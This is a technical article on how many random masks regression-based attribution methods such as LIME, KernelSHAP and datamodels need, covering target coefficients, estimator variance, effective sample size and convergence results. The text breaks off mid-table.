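# How many random masks regression-based attribution needs: sample cost, variance and convergence

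## Linear fits to random masks and what one sample costs

Regression-based attribution methods identify which parts of a machine-learning system drive its output. The user removes a random subset of the parts, records the system's output, repeats this with many other random subsets, and fits a linear model to the results. Each part's coefficient in the linear model is its attribution, an estimate of how much the output rises when the part is present. The best-known methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, explain a single prediction in terms of input features. Datamodels apply the same idea to a model's training examples, and several newer methods apply it to a model's internal components.

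Anyone who can switch parts of a system off and read its output can use these methods. But they take a lot of computation, because each record requires running the system again, or in some cases rebuilding it. Repeating a fit to a few hundred random subsets also gives somewhat different coefficients each time.

### The procedure

The user first picks d units that can be removed, such as words of a text, regions of an image, training examples, or components of a network. A mask is a vector z of d zeros and ones, with a one for each unit that stays in. A neural network usually cannot run with part of its input missing, so the user has to choose what replaces a removed unit. The user also chooses which number to record. For an image, the user might paint removed regions grey and record the probability of "dog". These choices define the value function v, which maps a mask to the measured output.

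Then the user draws n masks at random, measures v(z) for each, and looks for the intercept and coefficients that make

$$v(z) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \dots + \beta_d z_d$$

as accurate as possible over the n records. Usually this means least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the two sides. The arithmetic of the fit is cheap next to the measurements. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, note that evaluations of v typically dominate the cost, so n is the budget that matters.

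*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the term surrogate modelling for this procedure, and *DsDm* (2024), a paper on selecting training data, uses data regression. The linear form is a simplification because two units may matter only in combination, which no sum of separate effects can express. The residual is the part of v that the best linear fit cannot express.

### What one evaluation costs

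LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides a photograph into super-pixels, or contiguous patches of similar pixels, and greys out a random selection of them. Each evaluation takes relatively little compute because it needs only one forward pass, a single run of the trained network from input to output. On a 2016 laptop, 5,000 evaluations of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image classifier at the time, took about ten minutes.

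When the units are training examples, each sample takes far more computation, because you cannot remove an example from a model that has already learned from it. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) use CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. In their main setting, each mask keeps a random half of the training photographs. They train a new network from scratch on that half, show it a target image, and record the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes. Each evaluation therefore requires a full training run, which takes about 17 seconds on a single A100 graphics processor with heavily optimised code and a small network. The same retrained network can classify every target image, so one training run adds a record to thousands of regressions.

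Attention heads, the parallel modules through which a transformer passes information between positions in its input, fall somewhere between. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) studies a pair of models in which one sends internal states to the other. It zeroes about 5% of the sender's 1,152 heads at a time and records the pair's accuracy on 100 test questions. This requires no retraining, but each mask takes 100 runs of the whole pipeline, so the paper's 200 masks take 20,000 runs. The choice of output affects the compute per mask as much as the choice of unit does. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) records one output score on one sample, which takes less compute per mask, and uses 10,000 masks for each sample.

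Attribution to a model's internal components can take many more masks. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used 50,000 masks for the 2,306 convolutional filters of a small image network (about 22 per filter) and 200,000 masks for 82,944 components of a larger one (about 2.4 per component). They say that two to five times fewer masks would have worked about as well.

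Even when the chosen output is easy to compute, one evaluation of v can take many forward passes. In the SHAP family of methods, a common definition of v fills in the missing features with values drawn from other data and averages the model's output over the draws. With 100 draws, one evaluation takes 100 forward passes. Using fewer draws reduces the computation but leaves v itself noisy.

### Target coefficients

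Suppose somebody measured v for every possible mask, without noise. The linear fit would then have a definite answer, the target coefficients. But there is more than one such answer, because the fit depends on how much weight each mask carries in the sum of squares:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\dots,\beta_d} \; \sum_{z} \mu(z)\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i z_i - v(z)\Big)^2 .$$

The simplest choice is equal weight for all masks, μ(z) = 1, which corresponds to keeping or removing each unit by the toss of a fair coin. The coefficients are then the Banzhaf values, a quantity from the theory of cooperative games. Write D for the set of all units and v(S) for the output when exactly the units in S are present. The Banzhaf value of unit i is

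$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big),$$

the plain average, over all subsets of the other units, of what adding i changes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves the equivalence by checking that the derivatives of the squared error vanish at these values, and *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) builds an estimator on it.

The Shapley value, also from game theory, averages over orderings instead. Imagine the units joining one at a time in random order; the Shapley value of i is the average change in v at the moment i joins. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, give a formula for it which, sorted by the size of the subset, reads

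$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{s=0}^{d-1} m_i(s),$$

where m_i(s) is the average change in v from adding i to a subset that holds exactly s of the other units. Every subset size therefore gets the same total weight. One consequence is that the Shapley values add up exactly to the difference between the output with everything present and the output with nothing present, which Banzhaf values in general do not.

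Shapley values are also regression coefficients, a result that Musco and Witter trace back to Charnes and colleagues in 1988. The weights that produce them form the Shapley kernel,

$$\mu(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

where |z| is the number of units present. For d = 10, a mask with a single unit present has weight 0.1 and a mask with five present about 0.0014, so nearly empty and nearly full masks count for far more. At |z| = 0 and |z| = d the formula divides by zero. The infinite weight there means that the fit must pass exactly through those two masks, and the problem becomes

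$$\min_{\beta} \sum_{0<|z|<d} \mu(z)\Big(v(\mathbf{0}) + \sum_i \beta_i z_i - v(z)\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \beta_i = v(\mathbf{1}) - v(\mathbf{0}),$$

with **0** for the empty mask and **1** for the full one. Some software enforces the constraint only approximately: *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, allows a large constant such as a million in place of the infinite weights.

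KernelSHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced, solves a sampled version of this problem. It draws n masks with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel and minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(v(\mathbf{0}) + \sum_i \beta_i z_{ji} - v(z_j)\Big)^2$$

under the same constraint on the sum, where z_{ji} is entry i of the j-th mask. The masks already arrive in proportion to their weights, so the sampled sum needs no further weighting.

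LIME weights masks by closeness to the original input. Its objective is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi(z_j)\Big(v(z_j) - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i z_{ji}\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where D(x,z) is a distance between the original input x and its masked version, and σ is a width that the user sets. LIME also allows at most K non-zero coefficients. In practice it picks K units with LASSO, a form of least squares whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero, and refits those K by ordinary least squares. LIME's target depends on how often each mask turns up as well as on π, since a mask that appears twice counts twice. Ribeiro and colleagues draw the number of units to keep uniformly at random, so masks with very few or very many units present are much commoner than under coin tosses.

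A small made-up case shows how far apart these targets can lie. Let an image have three regions (front wheel, rear wheel and frame), and let a classifier output 1 for "bicycle" when all three are visible and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of each region is 1/3. The Banzhaf value is 1/4, because only one of the four subsets of the other two regions makes the third one matter. A LIME fit with a very small σ listens almost only to the full image and the three images with one region missing, and its coefficients approach 1 each. (If units interact only in pairs, Shapley and Banzhaf values coincide. The gap opens with interactions among three or more, and for ten regions that must all be visible it is 1/10 against 1/512.)

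This happens with real models too. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) compared LIME's exponential kernel with the Shapley kernel on two decision trees. The sizes of the attributions changed noticeably on a tree that used 3 of 100 features, and some estimated effects changed sign on a tree that used all ten of its features.

### Target, estimation error and faithfulness

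Two attributions for the same prediction can disagree for three separate reasons, and using more masks fixes only one of them. People tend to blame the sampling, often correctly.

The methods may have different targets. The target depends on v as well as the weights, and v depends heavily on what replaces a missing unit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). If an absent feature takes the value 0, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the reference point is (1, 0) instead, the first feature never changes, so its Shapley value is 0 and the second feature's is 1. Both answers are exact, so the difference is not sampling error. Shah and colleagues raise the same issue for internal components, warning that zeroing a component does not really remove it. The rest of the network receives activations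 unlike those it normally receives, and the coefficients describe its behaviour under that disturbance.

Estimation error is the distance between the coefficients from n masks and the target coefficients. It is the part of the error that using more masks reduces. Covert and Lee prove that KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the Shapley values as n grows, if v is bounded. At any finite n, some error remains. It comes from mask-sampling noise (the randomness in which masks are drawn) and, if v is random, from evaluation noise. For example, retraining on the same examples with another random seed gives a different model.

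The last possible problem is faithfulness, which is how well the fitted linear model predicts the system's output when units are removed. The bicycle classifier shows that a fit can have zero estimation error and still predict poorly. With all eight masks measured, the best linear fit under equal weights explains 43% of the variance in the output. The Shapley values are also exact, but when read as a linear model they predict a score of 2/3 for a bicycle with one wheel hidden, where the classifier gives 0. Ribeiro and colleagues give a starker example, in which a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". It responds to the tone of the whole picture, which greying out patches cannot reveal, however many masks are used.

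Faithfulness is easy to test. Shah and colleagues measure v on fresh masks not used in the fit and correlate the measurements with the predictions. The correlations were high for their image networks, but they fell when the fresh masks removed a different fraction of components than the fitting masks did. In a similar test of linear datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues report a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and actual average outputs on new random training subsets, which is surprisingly high for a linear approximation to training a deep network.

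Whether a linear fit is adequate for attention heads is less settled. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which fits interactions as well as separate effects, found that interactions account for a growing share of the measured effect in the deeper layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves interactions out, on the grounds that finding the few heads behind a skill does not require them. These positions are compatible because a linear fit can rank the right heads first and still poorly predict the effect of removing several of them. *See What I See, Know What I Think* describes its own linear fit as only a ranking heuristic.

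### From all masks to the fewest possible

Measuring all 2^d masks would eliminate estimation error, provided v has no noise of its own. The times below assume that one machine does all the work, taking ten milliseconds per forward pass and 17 seconds per retraining, the latter figure from Ilyas and colleagues.

| d | Masks | Forward passes | Retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 seconds | 4.8 hours |
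| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.9 hours | 206 days |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 357,000 years | about 600 million years |

Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact Shapley values at about d = 20. Some models, such as decision trees, avoid this limit. TreeSHAP uses a tree's branching structure to compute exact Shapley values in polynomial time. General neural networks have no such shortcut, so computing exact values for a photograph with 50 super-pixels is infeasible.

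The linear model has d coefficients and an intercept, so least squares has a unique solution only if the user measures at least d + 1 masks whose rows in the design matrix, including the intercept column, are linearly independent. If two units are always present or absent together in the sample, the fit cannot separate their effects. KernelSHAP gets the intercept and the sum of the coefficients from the empty and full masks, and needs d − 1 further independent masks for the rest. Using fewer masks requires an extra assumption, usually that most coefficients are close to zero. The two head-ranking papers rely on this assumption to use 200 masks for 1,152 heads and about 300 for 1,024.

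Using the minimum number of masks makes the answer unique, but not necessarily right. The bicycle classifier has four unknowns, and the coefficients depend on which four masks are used. Each of the following fits matches its own four measurements exactly. With the full image and the three images that hide one region, least squares gives every region a coefficient of 1. With the blank image and the three images that show one region, it gives every region a coefficient of 0. KernelSHAP, using the empty and full masks plus the two that show a single wheel, assigns 0 to each wheel and the entire score to the frame.

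## Why the fitted coefficients change from run to run

The bicycle classifier always gives the same output for the same mask, but the frame's coefficient was 0 or 1 depending on which four masks were used in the fit. Larger samples reduce this variation but don't eliminate it. Two runs of KernelSHAP with different random seeds usually disagree somewhat, even when the model is deterministic.

### How a deterministic model gives noisy coefficients

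Write the measured output for the j-th mask as

$$y_j = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i z_{ji} + r(z_j) + \varepsilon_j,$$

where the β are the target coefficients under equal weights, r is the residual, and ε is evaluation noise, which is zero for a deterministic model. Over all possible masks, r averages to zero and has no correlation with any unit. If it had one, some other choice of coefficients would fit better. But a random sample of n masks does not reproduce this balance. By chance, r may be slightly higher in the sampled masks that contain unit 3 than in those that lack it, and the fit then credits unit 3 with the difference.

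In matrix form, let X be the design matrix, with one row per mask and a first column of ones. Least squares gives

$$\hat\beta - \beta = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top (r + \varepsilon).$$

With ε = 0, refitting on the same masks gives the same coefficients. A new seed produces different masks, which change X and r, and therefore the error.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, attribute this variation in the coefficients to what they call a conspiracy between nonlinearity and random inputs. They illustrate it with a smooth, noiseless curve. Straight lines fitted to two different random sets of five points on the curve will differ, unless the curve is itself a straight line. Textbook regression theory usually treats the inputs as fixed and puts all the randomness in the output, so under its assumptions, coefficients fitted to a deterministic model have no sampling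 error. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the argument to many other kinds of regression, so replacing least squares with, say, a logistic fit does not avoid the problem.

If v is exactly additive, r is zero for every mask, and without evaluation noise the measurements satisfy y = Xβ. Least squares then returns β exactly for any set of masks that gives X full rank. For v = 3z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃, any four masks with linearly independent rows give an intercept of 0 and coefficients of 3, 2 and 1. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, make the same point for KernelSHAP. So for a deterministic model, all variation between full-rank runs comes from interactions between units.

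### How large the variation is

Suppose each unit stays in a mask independently with probability p, and n is much larger than d. The columns of X are then nearly uncorrelated, and the matrix formula reduces to a separate average for each unit:

$$\hat\beta_i - \beta_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \frac{(z_{ji}-p)\,\big(r(z_j)+\varepsilon_j\big)}{p(1-p)} .$$

Each term has mean zero, and the terms are independent, so the variance of the average is 1/n times the variance of one term. If r + ε is typically as large with unit i present as with it absent, the squared numerator averages p(1 − p)(σ_r² + σ_ε²), where σ_r² is the variance of the residual and σ_ε² that of the evaluation noise. This gives

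$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_i) \approx \frac{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n\,p(1-p)} .$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance, so halving the standard error takes four times as many masks. The residual and the evaluation noise enter the formula in the same way, and the formula doesn't depend on the size of the coefficient or directly on the number of units. But more units usually bring more interactions, which increase σ_r². The number of units also matters when n is only slightly above d, because the columns of X then correlate by chance and the true variance is higher than the formula gives.

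The assumption about the size of r + ε is the weak part. Buja and colleagues give a general result that does without it. For independent masks, their formula reduces to

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_i) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{E[(r+\varepsilon)^2 \mid z_i=1]}{p} + \frac{E[(r+\varepsilon)^2 \mid z_i=0]}{1-p}\right),$$

which is the variance of a difference between two averages, one over the roughly np masks that keep unit i and one over the n(1 − p) that remove it. At p = 1/2 the two formulas agree exactly. For other values of p they can differ a lot.

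Statisticians call the general version the sandwich formula because of how its matrices are arranged. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that it reduces to the textbook formula if the linear model is correct and the noise has the same variance everywhere. Otherwise, the textbook standard error can be too large or too small. In Buja and colleagues' analysis of homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the sandwich standard errors range from 0.58 to 1.84 times the textbook ones.

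### An example with three units

Take v = 3z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ + 4z₁z₂, with p = 1/2 and no evaluation noise. (The example is the author's own, and so is all the arithmetic on it, here and further on.) The best linear fit splits the interaction evenly between units 1 and 2:

$$-1 + 5z_1 + 4z_2 + z_3 .$$

The target coefficients are therefore 5, 4 and 1. What is left over is 4(z₁ − ½)(z₂ − ½), which equals +1 when units 1 and 2 are both present or both absent, and −1 when only one of them is there. Its variance is 1, so the standard error of each coefficient is

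$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n/4}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt n},$$

or 0.2 at n = 100 and 0.1 at n = 400.

Unit 3 is not part of the interaction, but its coefficient is as noisy as the others. Suppose 50 of 100 masks contain unit 3. Units 1 and 2 match (both present or both absent) in 30 of those 50 masks and in 25 of the other 50. The average residual is then 0.2 with unit 3 and 0 without it, so the fitted coefficient of unit 3 is about 1.2 instead of 1. Errors of this size are common, since 0.2 is one standard error.

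An error of 0.2 hardly matters for unit 1, whose coefficient is 5, but it is a fifth of unit 3's coefficient. Rankings among small coefficients are the least reliable. If there were a fourth unit with a coefficient of 1.1 and the residual stayed the same, the difference between the estimated coefficients of units 3 and 4 would have a variance of 8/n. It would take 3,200 masks for the gap of 0.1 to equal two standard errors.

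The short formula can be very rough when p changes. With p = 0.95, so that each mask removes about 5% of the units, the residual becomes 4(z₁ − 0.95)(z₂ − 0.95). It is tiny for most masks, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.036. The short formula then gives a variance of 0.76/n for every coefficient, down from 4/n. This is correct for unit 3, but for units 1 and 2 the general formula gives 13.7/n, about 18 times as much, because the residual is largest in the rare masks that remove one of them. Removing few units at a time therefore reduces the noise for units that act alone and increases it for units that interact. It also changes the value being estimated, since the coefficient of unit 1 is now 6.8 instead of 5.

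### What the regression saves

The coin-toss coefficients can also be estimated without fitting anything. For each mask, each present unit gets a score of 2v(z) and each absent unit gets −2v(z). A unit's average score over the masks estimates its coefficient. In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) analyse a general version, which divides by p and 1 − p instead of multiplying by 2, and verify that its expected value is exactly right. The method also takes little computation, since it needs no matrix and only one running total per unit.

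Unfortunately it is very noisy. The variance for unit i is

$$\frac{4\,E[v^2] - \beta_i^2}{n},$$

which contains the average squared output where the regression has the residual variance. In the three-unit example the eight outputs are 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 9 and 10, so E[v²] = 27.5 and the variance for unit 3 is 109/n. The regression has 4/n. At n = 100 the direct average has a standard error of 1.04 for a coefficient whose true value is 1, and it needs about 27 times as many masks to match the regression.

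Without the interaction term, v is additive and the regression is exact at full rank, but the direct average for unit 3 still has a variance of 49/n. The variance of the direct average also depends on the zero point of the output. Adding 100 to every measurement raises it from 109/n to 43,309/n but does not change the regression coefficients.

Li and colleagues prove that the error of a broad family of such averages, which includes estimators of Shapley values, grows with the average squared output in this way. They reduce the error by subtracting a constant from v, which does not change the expected answer. The best constant is the mean output under the sampling distribution. In the example the mean is 4, and subtracting it lowers the variance for unit 3 from 109/n to 45/n. Their algorithm estimates the mean from the same samples as it runs, and they prove that this adds an error of at most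 order 1/n².

The same trick works better with a better approximation. If we subtracted the whole best linear fit from v and then added its known coefficients back, only the residual would remain as noise, giving 4/n. In large samples, least squares achieves this even though the best fit isn't known in advance.

### Original and unbiased KernelSHAP

Shapley values allow the same comparison. Covert and Lee study two estimators, both of which draw masks in proportion to the Shapley kernel. The original KernelSHAP computes two averages from the sample,

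$$\hat A_n = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n z_j z_j^\top, \qquad \hat b_n = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n z_j\big(v(z_j)-v(\mathbf 0)\big).$$

The matrix Â_n records how often each pair of units appears together, and the vector b̂_n records the average gain in output associated with each unit. The solution of the constrained least-squares problem is

$$\hat\beta_n = \hat A_n^{-1}\left(\hat b_n - \mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^\top \hat A_n^{-1}\hat b_n - v(\mathbf 1)+v(\mathbf 0)}{\mathbf 1^\top \hat A_n^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right),$$

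where the second term shifts the coefficients so that they add up to v(**1**) − v(**0**). (A bold 1 that multiplies a matrix or vector is a column of d ones.)

Covert and Lee's observation is that there is no need to estimate the matrix. The user chose the sampling distribution, so the true matrix A = E[ZZᵀ], where Z is a random mask, follows from counting. Every diagonal entry is 1/2, because each unit is present half the time, and all the off-diagonal entries share one value that depends only on d. Only the vector b involves the model. Their unbiased KernelSHAP estimates it by

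$$\bar b_n = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n z_j v(z_j) - \tfrac12 v(\mathbf 0)\mathbf 1$$

and substitutes A and b̄_n for Â_n and b̂_n in the solution above.

Both estimators are consistent for bounded v, since the sample averages converge to A and b. The unbiased version is also correct on average at every n, because it is a linear function of b̄_n. Its distribution in large samples follows from the central limit theorem:

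$$\sqrt n\,(\bar\beta_n - \phi) \to \mathcal N\big(0,\; C\,\mathrm{Cov}(Zv(Z))\,C^\top\big), \qquad C = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top A^{-1}}{\mathbf 1^\top A^{-1}\mathbf 1} .$$

Its variance therefore falls as 1/n. Covert and Lee could not prove the same for the original version, which multiplies the inverse of the random Â_n by the random b̂_n.

Using the exact A makes the estimates much worse. Covert and Lee explained one prediction on census income data 250 times with each estimator and split the mean squared error into variance (the scatter of the runs around their own average) and squared bias (the squared distance from that average to the true values). Variance accounted for most of the error in both, but the original version had much less of it and virtually no bias.

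They then repeated the comparison on 100 predictions from each of several data sets. The variances below come from 100 runs per prediction with n = 256. The last column, from separate runs with n = 2,048, gives the number of samples the unbiased version needs for each sample of the original.

| Data set | Variance, unbiased | Variance, original | Samples needed, unbiased ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|
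| Census income | 0.0208 | 0.0007 | 30 |
| Bank marketing | 0.0125 | 0.0006 | 24 |
| German credit | 0.2561 | 0.0002 | 1,270 |
| Breast cancer subtypes | not reported | not reported | 36 |

The ratios hold for any accuracy threshold, as long as bias is negligible and variance falls as 1/n. The bias measurements support the first condition. The largest measured squared bias, 0.0026 on German credit, is what chance alone would produce. It belongs to the provably unbiased estimator, whose single-run variance there is 0.2561, and averaging 100 runs leaves 1/100 of that variance, or 0.0026.

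The unbiased version varies more than the original for the same reason that the direct average varies more than the regression. Its covariance contains the full output v(Z). If the sample happens to pair units 1 and 2 too often, the imbalance enters b̄_n. The exact A does not correct for it, but Â_n contains the same imbalance and largely cancels it. In the three-unit example, with KernelSHAP's sampling distribution, the variance for unit 3 is 55.6/n for the unbiased version and 2.7/n for the original, a ratio of 21. Covert and Lee do not explain the extreme figure for German credit. A large constant in the output could produce it, because the original version subtracts v(**0**) from each measurement while the unbiased version subtracts only the expected contribution of v(**0**).

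An unbiased estimator does not have to have this much variance. Li and colleagues point out that subtracting any function of the number of units present does not change the expected Shapley estimate. Subtracting an equal share of v(**1**) − v(**0**) for each unit present reduces the variance in the three-unit example from 55.6/n to 5.6/n. In their experiments on decision trees with known Shapley values, versions of unbiased KernelSHAP that subtract such a share were sometimes much more accurate than one that subtracts the best constant.

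### Asymptotic normality for the original version

Covert and Lee did check the 1/n rate for the original KernelSHAP empirically. On the census, bank and credit data, the product of n and the variance stayed roughly constant as n grew. Mayer and Wüthrich supply a proof. They use the constraint to eliminate the last unit, which leaves an ordinary regression on the d − 1 differences x_i = z_i − z_d. Let φ stand for the first d − 1 Shapley values and δ(z) for the gap between v(z) and the linear prediction from the exact Shapley values. Then

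$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\phi_n - \phi) \to \mathcal N\big(0,\; J^{-1} M J^{-1}\big), \qquad J = E[xx^\top], \quad M = E[\delta(z)^2\, xx^\top].$$

This is the sandwich formula again, but M contains the squared gap δ² where the unbiased version's covariance contains v. The result assumes that v is not linear. If v is linear, δ is zero and the estimate is exact at full rank.

Mayer and Wüthrich describe the result as new to the best of their knowledge. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) derived a closely related result five years earlier, for the large-sample behaviour of Shapley values from constrained least squares on sampled subsets.

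They also settle whether the original KernelSHAP is unbiased, but on a technicality. At any n, the sampled masks may lack full rank (all n draws could be the same mask). The problem then has no unique solution, so the estimator has no well-defined average. This doesn't address the bias among runs that do have full rank, which a standard large-sample argument suggests is very small. That bias comes from the product of two errors, one in Â_n and one in b̂_n, each of order 1/√n, so it is of order 1/n. Its square is of order 1/n², which soon becomes negligible next to a variance of order 1/n.

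Mayer and Wüthrich tested the normal approximation on a function of four features, v(z) = exp(−0.5z₁ + 0.1z₂ + 0.8z₃ − 0.2z₄) − 1. The exact Shapley values are about −0.603, 0.119, 0.945 and −0.240. They ran KernelSHAP 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes from 256 to 65,536, keeping only samples with full rank. The standard deviations of the estimates fell as 1/√n and agreed closely with the theory, even at n = 256.

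But I would not read too much into the good fit at 256, because four features have only 14 masks besides the empty and full ones.

Under the Shapley kernel, a sample of 256 includes each mask with two features present about 12 times on average and each of the others about 23 times, though one could measure all 14 masks directly instead. The example confirms the formula but does not show how well it works when n is a small multiple of d and most masks never appear. Musco and Witter note that when they first submitted their paper, nobody had proved an accuracy guarantee for KernelSHAP at any finite n unless every mask was measured.

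### When v is itself an estimate

So far each mask has had one exact output, but the measured v(z) is itself noisy when SHAP fills in the missing features from only a few background samples. Covert and Lee treat this as a stochastic cooperative game, whose value function V(z, U) depends on both the mask z and a random quantity U, such as the background row.

They define the Shapley value of such a game by averaging a unit's contribution over both the orderings and the values of U. Because Shapley values are linear in v, this gives the same answer as first averaging V over U and then computing Shapley values. It follows that there is no need to pin down v(z) accurately before moving on to the next mask. Their estimator draws a mask z_j and a value u_j together, measures V(z_j, u_j) once, and replaces b̂_n by

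$$\tilde b_n = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n z_j\big(V(z_j,u_j) - E_U[V(\mathbf 0,U)]\big).$$

(The printed formula has 1/2 instead of 1/n, apparently a misprint, since the accompanying algorithm takes an average.) The result is still consistent, and unbiased KernelSHAP remains unbiased after the corresponding change.

The variance formula for independent masks shows why one draw per mask is a good choice. Suppose the budget is N forward passes and the user spends k of them on each mask. There are then N/k masks, each with evaluation noise of variance σ_ε²/k, and the variance of a coefficient is

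$$\frac{k\,\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{N\,p(1-p)} .$$

Repeated draws on the same mask reduce the evaluation noise but not the residual, so one draw per mask (k = 1) is best whenever there is a residual. Suppose the three-unit example had evaluation noise of variance 4 per draw. With 10,000 forward passes, 100 masks with 100 draws each give a standard error of 0.20, and 10,000 masks with one draw each give 0.045. This assumes that each mask gets fresh, independent draws and that every pass takes the same compute. If changing the mask takes much more compute, as when each mask requires retraining, several draws per mask can be better.

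Covert and Lee tested the idea on SAGE, which attributes a model's overall predictive performance to its features, and on Shapley Effects, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to each feature. Estimators that averaged over the data set for every mask were too slow to run to convergence, and the versions that used one draw per mask were much faster. The original regression was again often faster than the unbiased one, but with paired sampling the unbiased version was slightly faster for SAGE. This is less surprising when evaluation noise is large, because the noise enters both estimators and subtracting a linear fit cannot remove it.

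In SAGE, a single draw can replace the outer average over examples, but not the inner average, which is the model's average prediction given the features that are present. SAGE computes the loss from that inner average, so replacing it with a single prediction changes the expected loss, and more masks would not correct this. For squared error, the replacement adds the variance of the prediction to the expected loss.

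If every mask reuses the same background rows, the measured v is deterministic and repeated runs converge to a common answer, but that answer is specific to those rows. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* separates the error into one term for estimating v from finite data and another for sampling the subsets. Drawing more masks shrinks only the second term. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) points out that measuring the noise in each v(z) requires at least two draws for it.

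Errors in v also matter more for some masks than for others. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (2020) proves that if v̂ is an estimate of v, the exact Shapley values of the two satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \big(\phi_i(v)-\phi_i(\hat v)\big)^2 \le \frac2d \sum_{z}\big(v(z)-\hat v(z)\big)^2,$$

where the sum on the right runs over all 2^d masks. Typical errors do far less damage than this worst case. The bound is reached when the only errors are equal and opposite ones in the empty and full masks. KernelSHAP builds those two measurements into its constraints, so an error there stays in the answer however many other masks the user draws. Covert and Lee's procedure accordingly computes the averages for the empty and full masks before the sampling starts.

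## How many perturbations LIME needs

LIME lets the user choose the number of masks, and the defaults in common software differ a lot. The original package draws 1,000 masks to explain an image and 5,000 to explain a text. A library from DEEL, a research project on explainable machine learning, draws 150. About a thousand equally weighted masks would often be enough. But LIME weights its masks by closeness to the original input, so depending on the settings, a thousand masks can be equivalent to nearly a thousand equally weighted ones, about twenty, or one.

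### Effective sample size

Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weights to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise. In *understanding lime*, a set of reading notes on their paper, goodekat noted that this depends on which weights the user chooses.

The trouble starts when the image version of the software draws masks, because it keeps each region of the picture with probability 1/2 (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). The method in the 2016 paper first drew the number of regions to keep. A typical mask from the software therefore removes about half the regions and looks little like the original picture. With d = 20 regions, only one mask in 776 removes three or fewer.

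Statisticians measure the loss from unequal weights by the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \pi(z_j)\big)^2}{\sum_j \pi(z_j)^2} .$$

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single weight is much larger than the rest. A weighted average of n independent measurements is as noisy as a plain average of n_eff of them. For regression coefficients, n_eff is only a rough guide, but it is good enough to show when the weighting leaves far too few effective samples.

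Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, study the kernel π(z) = exp(−s/σ²), where s is the number of regions that the mask removes. (This is LIME's exponential kernel with Euclidean distance, because the squared distance between a mask and the full mask is s.) For coin-toss masks the share that counts has a simple limit as n grows:

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \to \left(\frac{(1+q)^2}{2(1+q^2)}\right)^{d}, \qquad q = e^{-1/\sigma^2} .$$

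For d = 20 and σ = 5 the limit is 0.99, so nearly every mask counts in full. For σ = 1 it is 0.021, which makes 1,000 masks worth about 21. The fit has 21 unknowns, counting the intercept. (Individual runs vary around this figure, because the sum depends heavily on whether any mask that removes only two or three regions turns up.)

Tan and colleagues concentrate on σ = 0.25. A mask that removes ten of the 20 regions then has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Among 1,000 masks, the one that removes the fewest regions usually removes three or four, and a mask that removes one more has a weight about nine million times smaller. Only the mask or masks that remove the fewest regions therefore have any real influence on the fit.

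### The penalty term

The weights affect an unpenalized fit only through their ratios. But the default software uses ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the weighted squared error, with λ = 1, so the absolute size of the weights matters too. If the weights are tiny, the penalty dominates and shrinks all coefficients close to zero.

Write π̄ for the average weight and p for the share of the total weight on masks that keep a given unit. With enough masks and an unpenalised intercept, ridge regression multiplies each coefficient by roughly

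$$\frac{n\,\bar\pi\,p(1-p)}{n\,\bar\pi\,p(1-p) + \lambda} .$$

The table gives this factor for d = 20, n = 1,000 and λ = 1, along with the number of masks needed, in the long run, for each effective mask.

| Distance and width | Weight of a half-empty mask | Masks per effective mask | Factor from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
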